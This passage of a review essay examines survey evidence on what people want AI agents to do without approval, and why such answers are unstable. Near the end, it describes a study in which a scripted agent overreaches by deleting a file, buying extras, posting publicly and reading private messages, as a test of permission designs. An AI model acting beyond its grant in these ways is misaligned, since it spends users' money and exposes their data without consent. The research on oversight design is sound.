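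Shao and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings lay between tasks. In their model, a typical task differs from the average task by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, while individual answers about the same task typically differ from its average by more than a whole point. The task does make a real difference, as they conclude, but a small one. Two people who do the same task will often differ in their ratings of it by more than the average ratings of two tasks differ. A single fixed limit for everyone who does a task would suit many of them badly, which is a reason to use such ratings for defaults that workers can change.

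### Wanted or needed?

WORKBank's other main instrument is the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to do its best work. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully, and at H5 it needs continuous human involvement to function at all.

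Workers rated each task by imagining that an AI system was assisting them and estimating "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete it effectively. Shao and colleagues report these estimates as the level of involvement that workers want. On that interpretation, equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editors were the only group who mostly wanted human involvement to be essential.

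But the question is about what the task needs, and the levels are defined by how well the agent performs. A credit analyst who hates reading financial statements may want an AI to do all of it (a 5 on the automation question) but believe that it would misjudge borrowers without her help (H4). An illustrator may think that an AI needs no help to produce a book cover (H1) but want it to have nothing to do with his own covers (a 1 on the automation question). A developer who mistook these beliefs for wishes would keep the analyst doing work she wants to give up and let an agent take over the illustrator's work entirely.

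Later researchers have mostly repeated the "desired" reading. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes the scale as a rubric of preferred human involvement. So does *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026), which adapts it to twelve student tasks such as formatting citations and debugging code. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asked workers how much of their collaboration "would be needed" and interpreted the answers as preferences for human intervention.

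Some workers probably rated how much human involvement they wanted, not how much they thought was necessary. They had just said how much they wanted the AI to do, and people often answer the question they think a researcher has in mind. The ratings don't distinguish these workers from those who took the question literally. This also affects the comparison with AI experts, who rated the same tasks on the same scale and generally thought less human involvement was necessary. Part of that gap may come from different views of what AI can do, not different preferences.

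### Everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to everyday life. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine areas such as travel, personal finance, physical health and communication. Each of their 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, so the same person might rate booking a trip, tracking a budget and keeping a journal. This produced 2,601 ratings but fewer than 60 for a typical scenario, so the researchers compare areas of life rather than individual tasks.

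Their main question closely follows the one in WORKBank. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The answer options, scored from 0 to 4, were none, a little, a moderate amount, a lot, and the entire amount.

Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), learning (2.26), household management (2.09), personal finance (2.07), work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93). Mental health and emotional support was well below the rest at 1.51. Overall, 15 per cent of answers were "the entire amount" and 16 per cent were "none".

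Average ratings can hide disagreement. For personal finance, the average was almost exactly "a moderate amount", but 17 per cent of answers were for the AI to do everything and nearly 19 per cent were for it to do nothing. A limit set in the middle would disappoint the people who gave either answer.

The names of the areas can also mislead. The communication scenarios were drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service. Someone who wants an AI to draft every email may still want to send each one herself. The medication scenario was about keeping track of medicines and doses, and did not mention ordering a refill. Among the travel scenarios, booking a trip spends money, while making a packing list or finding a restaurant commits the user to nothing. These areas may have scored well partly because many of their scenarios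 give the agent little power to do harm.

The respondents were also unrepresentative of Americans. Wheeler and colleagues recruited them through their own networks and then through Prolific, and accepted only people who had used AI before. More than half used language models at least daily, and 62 per cent had a positive or very positive attitude to AI. The averages would probably be lower in a sample that included people who avoid AI.

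Wheeler and colleagues then used a regression model to find what predicted the answers. Trust was the strongest predictor. Respondents who rated their trust in the agent one point higher on a five-point scale wanted, on average, 0.473 points more automation, with the other factors held constant. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected it to save them money, or wanted the AI to take the lead when working with a person. Those who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less. Because all the data came from one questionnaire, the model cannot show whether trust leads people to delegate or whether people who like delegating report more trust.

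The effect of trust is a little surprising, because the question's premise was that the AI could do the whole task. Perhaps respondents did not fully accept this premise. Or they may have accepted that the AI could do the task but still expected occasional mistakes, or doubted whose interests it would serve. In either case, they were judging a hypothetical competent system, so a developer cannot infer from their answers that they would allow the same autonomy to a real agent that fails one time in twenty.

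Concern about privacy had no independent effect (a coefficient of 0.003), even though respondents worried about it a good deal, particularly in mental health and personal finance. The model holds trust constant and compares tasks within the same area of life, so this coefficient leaves out any effect that privacy concern has by lowering trust in an agent or by making people warier of delegating anything in an area such as personal finance. The result therefore doesn't justify relaxing limits on what an agent may share.

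Wheeler and colleagues found that people did not want noticeably less automation when a task mattered more to the wellbeing of people they cared about. This weakly supports protecting third parties with fixed rules, because users' own preferences did not seem to take account of them. The support is weak because the researchers asked about loved ones and not about the strangers who receive an agent's messages.

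They did ask how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task successfully, in wording very similar to that of the Human Agency Scale. With the other factors held constant, the answers had almost no relation to how much of the task people wanted the AI to do. This is what one would expect if the collaboration people think a task needs is separate from how much of it they want the AI to do.

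### How people describe the agent they want

Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task also described, in their own words, how it should do it. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of these replies by theme. In about 66 per cent of them, respondents asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. In a quarter, they asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate available times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Another wanted it to adjust health routines autonomously but give them a chance to review major changes.

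Wheeler and colleagues call this arrangement bounded autonomy, and conclude that participants often favoured an AI that does much of the work while a person keeps the final say. But only 8.8 per cent of replies explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override. Others may have wanted such a right without mentioning it, because nobody had asked them about approval, and someone who writes "help me schedule" may assume that the agent will check with her. Evidence for a widespread wish to approve actions therefore has to come from surveys that ask about approval directly.

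The replies also show which parts of a task people separate. For appointments, 77 per cent of replies asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and the respondent who wanted to approve the time was happy for the agent to do all the searching. One person who wanted an agent to cancel a subscription asked only for proof afterwards that it had done so. Both respondents could naturally choose a rating of "a lot", which would not show that one needs an approval prompt and the other needs proof of completion.

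### Polls of whole populations

National polls include people who don't use AI, and some contain direct questions about supervision. In late June 2026 YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its volunteer panel, weighted to match the population, what they would be willing to let AI do "without human review or oversight". Even the most acceptable tasks had little support. Twenty-eight per cent would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase, and the same share would let it handle and reply to their calls and messages. A quarter would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. At the other extreme, 65 per cent said they definitely would not let AI fly a plane they were on.

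Willingness to delegate varied greatly with experience of AI. Of those who used AI tools at least daily, 52 per cent would let AI negotiate a major purchase unsupervised, compared with 8 per cent of those who never used them. This gap helps explain why a survey confined to AI users, such as Wheeler's, finds so much willingness to delegate. It also makes "the public's view" an unreliable basis for a default. If a company sets the default to suit the people who will start with it, daily users are the better guide, but they are a poor guide to the feelings of people who receive the agent's messages.

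YouGov also found that 46 per cent of parents would let AI monitor their child's phone and messages and alert them to problems. The survey included only adults, so the children whose messages the AI would read were not asked.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a larger survey of 5,154 US adults, also recruited online without random sampling, in July 2026. The survey covered decisions about people: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Respondents could allow AI to assist without allowing it to decide. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. 34 per cent would let it assist in hiring and 26 per cent in parole. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involvement.

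Both polls covered loans, but their results differ. A quarter of YouGov's respondents would let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without oversight, while fewer than one in ten of those in the Rutgers survey would let it make the final call unsupervised. The polls were only a few weeks apart, so a shift in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. YouGov asked people how willing they were to accept unsupervised AI, and its figure includes those who said "probably". The Rutgers researchers also offered AI assistance as an answer, which some people who would tolerate an unsupervised decision may well have preferred. The samples differ too, but the difference in answer options could account for the gap on its own.

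*American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling, asked more broadly what role AI should play in various activities. Seventy-four per cent thought it should have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70 per cent in searching for financial crimes and 46 per cent in giving people mental health support. Seventy-three per cent wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith. No more than about a third wanted AI to have a big role in any of the activities. A "role" could mean anything from tidying data to making the decision, so these results help to identify where people object to AI altogether but give little information about what they would let it do elsewhere.

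Pew Research Center's newer *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) covers two tasks that a personal agent might do, but in healthcare. It asked half of a sample of 3,488 adults whether a healthcare provider should tell them when it uses AI for particular tasks. Sixty-four per cent wanted to know if AI was ordering their prescription refills and 56 per cent if it was scheduling an appointment, compared with 81 per cent for making a diagnosis. The question was about disclosure, and a patient may want to know that software orders her refills without objecting to it. She may also feel differently about an agent that she has chosen herself. In the full sample, 63 per cent wanted more say over whether AI is used in their healthcare, and 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had.

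### Asking first

Global Dialogues, a recurring international survey, asked people more directly whether AI agents should ask before acting. It is run by the Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on how AI should develop. Participants answer through an AI-enabled interface that also gathers their reasons, according to the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. For the sixth round, which was about agents, the project surveyed about 1,000 people in around 70 countries, in a sample it describes as stratified and representative.

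According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask permission before high-stakes tasks such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if that made the agents slower. Among people who used AI at work every day, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes were very important.

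This is the clearest evidence that people want approval prompts, and it comes from well beyond the United States. It is more convincing because people chose approval even though it would slow things down. But the choice did not include having to answer thirty prompts a day, and users of Anthropic's coding product sometimes tune prompts out. "High-stakes" is also a broad term. Organising family logistics might mean moving a child's swimming lesson or booking flights for six people, and a user who wants an agent to ask before high-stakes actions still has to decide which of those qualifies. Finally, few participants had any experience of what they were judging. The Collective Intelligence Project found that almost nobody had yet delegated financial tasks to AI.

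In a second poll, YouGov asked Americans how much an AI agent could spend on shopping without their approval. Fifty-six per cent would not allow it to shop at all, and 10 per cent would let it spend $25 or more. Among people who already used AI to find recipes, 34 per cent ruled out shopping by an agent and 22 per cent would allow $25 or more. Software could enforce a dollar limit as respondents gave it, whereas someone would first have to interpret answers such as "a lot" or "a big role".

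### Common patterns and incompatible scales

The surveys agree more on how tasks rank than on how much people would delegate. People are more willing to give AI logistics and routine information work than emotional support, matters of faith or decisions about other people. This holds for the 2019 survey of 100 tasks, Wheeler's nine areas and Pew's list of activities. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found a similar pattern. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes, handling their finances or making medical diagnoses. Usually only a minority would delegate a task fully. People who trust AI or already use it are willing to delegate more.

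Even the ranking of domains can change with the question. Wheeler's respondents wanted the most automation in travel, but the median they would pay for it as a one-time service was $5, tied with mental health for the lowest. People may want an AI to plan their holiday without valuing that service very much. Work had one of the lower averages for desired automation but the highest median payment, $15.

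The levels themselves cannot go on a common scale, because the most permissive answer means something different in each survey.

| Survey | Who answered | What they graded | Most permissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan | US users of Mechanical Turk | How much AI assistance they would prefer | AI decides and acts with no human involvement |
| Shao and colleagues | Workers in 104 US occupations | How much they want a capable AI to do a task for them | Entirely |
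| Wheeler and colleagues | US adults who had used AI | How much of a task they want a capable AI to do | The entire amount |
| YouGov on unsupervised tasks | US adult citizens | Willingness to let AI act without review | Definitely willing |
| Rutgers | US adults | AI's part in decisions about people | The final call, without supervision |
| Pew Research Center on AI's role | US adults | The size of AI's role in an activity | A big role |
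| Collective Intelligence Project | People in about 70 countries | Asking permission against working faster | An agent that acts without asking |

Wheeler's "entire amount" describes a share of the work and Rutgers' "final call" describes a kind of authority, so they are not the same point on one scale. An agent can do all the work of booking a trip and still wait for the traveller to confirm it. It can also have complete authority over a very small job, such as choosing the cheaper of two trains. Lubars and Tan's scale included an answer in which the AI does the task and asks for confirmation. WORKBank and Wheeler's survey use finer scales for the amount of work, but neither has such an answer.

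Answers to broad questions about money and shopping are a poor guide to whether people would let an agent pay their electricity bill without asking. In Wheeler's survey, people wanted a capable AI to do slightly more than "a moderate amount" of their personal finance tasks. In the Global Dialogues, most wanted an agent to ask before it handled money. More than half of Americans told YouGov that they would not let an agent shop for them at all. None of these questions was about a familiar bill for roughly the usual amount, and someone could give all three answers and still be glad to have an agent pay that bill without telling them. To find out, a survey would have to specify the payee, the amount and whether the payment could be reversed, then let respondents choose whether the agent may pay, must ask first, or may not pay at all.

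## How stable and informed the answers are

Even a survey that specific would depend on respondents having a view to report. Someone who has never used an agent has probably never thought about whether one should pay their electricity bill without telling them, but they will still tick a box on a questionnaire. Political scientists have worried about such answers since the 1960s.

### Opinions that form during the interview

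People often give different answers when researchers interview them more than once. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) argued that large parts of the American electorate had no meaningful beliefs, even about issues that politicians had fought over for years. On his account, these people answered out of politeness and chose almost at random, which produced what he called "nonattitudes".

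Some people will even give an opinion about something that doesn't exist. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) describes a survey in which its political scientist George Bishop asked whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. A third of respondents took a firm position on the act, which Bishop had invented. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) later varied the questions about three made-up issues. They concluded that people gave opinions largely because the way interviewers asked the question and handled "don't know" replies made them feel pressure to answer.

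Invented laws are an extreme case, and two-thirds of Bishop's respondents gave no opinion on one. But Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, warn that pollsters can also manufacture opinion about real policies that people know little about. They ran experiments on one such law, the USA Patriot Act. AI agents are also unfamiliar to most of the public, so a survey about them should at least make it easy to answer "I haven't thought about it." A developer still has to choose a starting setting for people who give that answer, but cannot then present it as their preference.

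The political scientist Christopher Achen instead blamed vague questions, arguing that people have stable attitudes but struggle to fit them to the wording. Someone asked about an agent "handling payments" might think of a parking fee when surveyed in January and her rent when surveyed in June. Naming the payee and the amount would solve much of the problem if Achen is right, but if Converse is right, people would still be guessing.

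Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected both explanations and proposed, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, that most people hold conflicting considerations about most issues. People answer from whichever ones come to mind, especially those raised by recent events or earlier questions. When interviewers returned to the same people after six months, only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answers to typical political questions, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37 per cent of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73 per cent of those first asked about admitting American reporters to Russia.

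Zaller and Feldman's earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), supports the idea that people have conflicting views rather than none. They analysed two rounds of interviews, about a month apart, in which people explained what was on their minds as they considered three policy questions. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, and about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides of an issue over the two interviews. Similarly, someone answering a question about bill payments might think of fraud if the previous question was about scams and of late fees if it was about forgetfulness, and her answer would be sincere either way.

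Answers in the 1987 study were also unusually stable. Zaller and Feldman thought this was probably because the interviews were close together and people had to discuss their ideas. The study cannot separate the two causes, but a survey about agents could easily ask respondents to name one thing that could go well and one that could go badly.

### Choosing and pricing

People's preferences can also depend on how they express them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest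 price at which they would sell each bet.

A student who prefers the safer bet should want at least as much money for it as for the long shot. Yet 73 per cent of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. The effect was weaker among 14 students who played for real money and were reminded of their earlier answers, but they still priced the long shot higher in about 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

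Some surveys about agents ask for a rating, some ask for a choice between arrangements, and YouGov asked for a spending limit in dollars. Someone might say no when asked whether an agent may shop unsupervised, but enter $50 when asked for a spending limit, because the second question makes them think about amounts instead of mistakes. It isn't clear which answer better reflects what they want. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for answers in the form the rule will take. Even then, people may approve things when they are busy that they ruled out in the survey.

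### Asking twice in one sitting

Six months is long enough for people to change their minds for good reasons. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, removed that possibility by repeating a question a few questions later in the same survey. Most of their questions were conjoint questions, in which people choose between two options, such as political candidates, whose features the researchers vary. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of respondents gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone had answered at random.

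Very different populations could produce the same 23 per cent rate of changed answers. If a person picks one of two options with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This equals 0.23 when *p* is about 0.87, so everybody could have a clear leaning and depart from it about one time in eight. Alternatively, 46 per cent of people could be choosing at random with equal odds while the rest always give the same answer. A developer could learn what everyone in the first population wanted by asking each user a few times, but almost half of users in the second would have no preference to learn.

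Jenke and King attribute much of the instability in survey answers to randomness inherent in human decisions, and argue that neither missing preferences nor bad questions explain most of it. When they rewrote four questions from a long-running American election survey to meet modern standards, people's answers were not significantly more stable. In another experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in each of four races. Someone trying to get the better candidate as often as possible should choose A every time, but 45 per cent did not. That figure may exaggerate how random people are, since some voters deliberately spread their votes to avoid being wrong in every race.

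When asked again, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53 per cent changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. That figure includes people who moved by a single point. Random answers would differ about 86 per cent of the time on a seven-point scale, compared with 50 per cent for a question with two options, so 53 per cent is less alarming than it looks. Still, the results suggest that people would answer more consistently if they chose between "may pay", "must ask" and "may not pay" than if they used a finely graded scale with a paragraph of explanation.

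Answers also became less stable when people hurried. In one experiment, answers were about as stable as coin flips when people had only two seconds to respond, and instability fell to 26 per cent among those who had six seconds. Respondents who said they were very preoccupied with things such as work, health or money were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than those who were not preoccupied at all. Jenke and King suggest removing preoccupied and rushed respondents, but warn that the results then describe a different population. Excluding these people would be a serious loss when setting limits for agents. A woman looking after two children and a sick parent may give unstable answers, but she may also be the person who most needs an agent's help and has the least time for its approval prompts.

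Their simplest advice is to ask the most important question twice in the same survey. If 10 per cent of people change their answer about bills and 40 per cent change their answer about messages, a developer has much better grounds for a firm rule about bills than for one about messages.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

The average answer can be stable even when individual people's answers are not. If some people accidentally rate a task too high and others too low, and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel out in a large sample. Defenders of public opinion therefore reply to Converse that the public can have a coherent view even when many of its members have vague ones.

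*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, gives this argument some support. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Jenke and King's respondents often changed their answers to this kind of question. Yet people in this experiment chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, with similar results for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents leaned towards safety in all seven countries, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. The experiment was about regulation in general, so it does not show where people want an agent to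 stop and ask.

Random errors tend to cancel out when answers are averaged, but not when a limit depends on the share of people who pass a threshold. Suppose that 80 per cent of people truly accept an agent paying a familiar bill alone, and that everyone has a 13 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer. The survey would record acceptance from 87 per cent of those who accept and 13 per cent of those who don't, or about 72 per cent of the sample. If the rule requires 75 per cent, the agent would have to ask first, however many people took part. Such errors pull the recorded share towards 50 per cent. Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking people twice, then use it to correct the share.

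A larger survey gives a more precise average, but it does not remove a mistake that most respondents share. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers, on average, saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to the technology. The workers were making a forecast, so they may still be right. But if they are too pessimistic, the error will also affect comfort ratings, because workers in the WORKBank survey wanted less automation for tasks whose loss might cost them their job.

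People may also share a wrong picture of what they are rating. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 per cent of US adults said that chatbots were the first technology they thought of when they thought of AI, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. About half did not use chatbots. Someone who pictures a chatbot will underestimate the risk of letting an agent make payments, because she can ignore a bad answer but may not get a payment back. Someone who pictures the Terminator will overestimate the risk, but the two groups may not be the same size, so their errors may not cancel out.

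The wording of a question can shift everyone's answers in the same direction. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, changed how questions framed four political issues and found that patterns of support changed for two of them. A survey could describe the same permission as letting an agent "save you time by paying routine bills" or letting it "spend your money without asking". If 62 per cent agree with the first wording and 45 per cent with the second, a margin of error of three points badly understates the uncertainty. Researchers can test for this by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

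### How many answers a task needs

Task-by-task surveys divide their respondents among many tasks, and the small sample for each task adds uncertainty. Wheeler and colleagues tested 45 everyday scenarios, each of which received about 58 answers. If 40 per cent of 58 people say that an agent may act alone, the standard error of that share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 58), or about 6.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 53 per cent. Because that range includes 50 per cent, a developer could not be confident which view the majority held.

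Cutting the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 answers per scenario. Covering all 45 scenarios would take roughly 46,000 answers, or more than 5,000 people rating nine scenarios each. This calculation assumes a random sample, and a group of AI users would not represent people who avoid AI, however large it was.

The standard error of an average rating is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number. Shao and colleagues ranked 844 work tasks by how much workers wanted to automate them. Suppose a task in a ranking like theirs has eight ratings on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is then 1.2/√8, or about 0.42 points, so the 95 per cent margin is more than 0.8 points in each direction. A task that scores 3.4 could belong well above the middle of the scale or somewhat below it.

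Measurement theory expresses the problem as reliability, the share of the total variance in a set of scores that reflects true differences. If an observed score is a true score plus an unrelated random error, then

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not due to error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zaller and Feldman report that error usually makes up half or more of the variance in answers to an attitude question, so a single answer usually has a reliability of 0.5 or below.

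Differences between people count as true differences if the ratings are used to give each user a suitable default, but as noise if they are used to rank tasks. In WORKBank, a typical task differed from the average task by only about a quarter of a point. The table shows how the number of ratings changes the result if that is the true spread between tasks and the standard deviation is still assumed to be 1.2. The last column is for a task whose true average is 3.2, when the developer allows automation only above 3.

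| Ratings per task | Standard error | Reliability of the task's average | Chance that the task lands below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 20% |
| 58 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 5% |

With eight ratings, nearly one in three such tasks would fall on the wrong side of the line by chance. Tasks at the top and bottom of a ranking are also likely to be less extreme than they appear, because rating errors help to put them there. If the average task scores 3 and one with eight ratings scores 4, the best estimate of its true score is only 3 + 0.26 × 1, or about 3.3. A developer who let agents do the ten highest-scoring tasks on their own would be relying partly on noise.

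Grouping similar tasks means each average is based on more answers, but a developer could not tell from a stable score for "paying bills" what to do about a first invoice from an unknown sender.

### Objections to performance and objections of principle

People may drop an objection to AI when the technology improves, even if a survey measured that objection precisely. In their 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate such objections from ones that would remain. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults each rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. They also answered questions measuring moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong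 whatever its benefits.

Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI and 58 per cent with the better and cheaper version. About 12 per cent stayed off limits on moral grounds. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) gives repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7, including 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists and 2.17 for file clerks. People objected much less to AI that helps a human worker. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), support for this use was 94 per cent with current AI and almost 96 per cent with the improved version.

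The overall shift is based on 23,570 ratings, but each occupation received only about 25, so the position of any single occupation is much less certain. Asking people to rate the same job again after describing a better AI also makes the researchers' interest fairly obvious, and some respondents may have raised their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. Others may not have believed the premise. A parent who cannot imagine software looking after a toddler better than a person would reject it at any stated level of performance, and her doubt about the software would look like an objection in principle.

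Riley warns that people may feel less comfortable once automation happens and they have more at stake. The experiment also concerned whole occupations, so it cannot show whether people would still want an agent's payments approved if they learned that its error rate had fallen from one in twenty to one in a thousand. Researchers could test that by telling randomly assigned groups different error rates.

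Other researchers have looked for principled objections more directly. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people were generally averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion persisted when the decisions turned out well, but weakened when the machine only gave advice. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people preferred human fund managers when investment decisions had moral undertones. These studies predate today's agents, so participants were judging machines they had little chance to use.

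*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of military AI, measures principled opposition by asking people whether they agree with absolute statements, such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper acknowledges that such statements are poorly suited to measuring opposition that depends on results. That would require questions that vary factors such as civilian harm or legality. It is also easy to agree with "never" when the question doesn't mention what a ban would sacrifice. The registered trial *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* is designed to ask roughly 1,500 US adults how well an AI would have to perform before they accepted it for decisions such as those of a judge. It randomly varies whether the AI acts alone or under human oversight, which is the comparison that matters most for autonomy limits. The registry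 lists the trial as in development, with no results.

A cheaper method is to ask people why they object. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts written explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs possible outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an action or a person as valuable in itself. The worry that an agent might pay the wrong company is about performance. But someone who says that a bereaved friend deserves a message from a person would still object if the agent wrote better. Some objections fit neither group well. If a user wants to approve payments because nobody would refund a mistake, a refund guarantee might satisfy her even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

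A limit based on poor performance should come with a test result that would relax it, while a limit based on principle should not loosen when a new model comes out. Like any ceiling, a limit based on principle still needs a justification beyond the ratings.

### Changes from year to year

Public feeling about AI has also shifted, though not steadily. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Sampling error could explain the differences among the later figures of 51,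 50 and 52 per cent.

Growing familiarity does not fully explain this pattern. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2026, while overall concern hardly changed. General concern about AI also does not translate directly into a limit on an agent's autonomy. A user can worry about AI's effect on employment, as more Americans now do, and still be happy for her agent to move a dental check-up.

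The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited has been flat since 2023, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. The share rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. A company that checked only the national figure each year would have missed both changes and seen no reason to revisit its defaults.

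Even these figures don't show how many individuals changed their answers. Pew recruits respondents from a standing panel, but McClain and Park compare results for whole samples, and a steady total could mean either that few people changed their minds or that equal numbers moved each way. A developer can leave people's settings alone for a year if the same people keep giving the same answers, but should make the settings easy to change and ask again sooner if many of them switch back and forth. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to ask the same people the same question about the same action more than once, and record whether they had used an agent in between.

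## What people permit when an agent is running

A few researchers have asked people what an agent may do (their stated preferences) and then recorded what they allow or block while one is running (their observed choices). The two often differ, so a developer who bases limits on a survey can't assume users will be content with them. It isn't obvious which should take priority when they conflict.

### A simulated day

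In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. They first answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, two each on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The possible answers were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". The participants then supervised an agent through a scripted day that included sorting out an inbox and getting to the airport.

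Eleven of the agent's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, served the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent tried to add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read recent bank transactions, read private messages and call the airport to confirm the flight.

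Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote a standing rule for each of the four categories before the day began, using the same three options. In that group, five actions outside the categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran without a prompt.

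| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. This approach blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

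Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatic" for 10. They therefore decided most cases of overreach themselves, and they approved 133 of the 199 they saw (66.8 per cent). Only 15 cases ran automatically.

The approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so more permissive participants answered them. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even when cases that a rule blocked or allowed automatically are included, 60 per cent of the 245 cases of overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40 per cent when people approved every action. Yan's experiment cannot identify the cause, but one guess is that people who had just written rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions, and looked less closely at the prompts.

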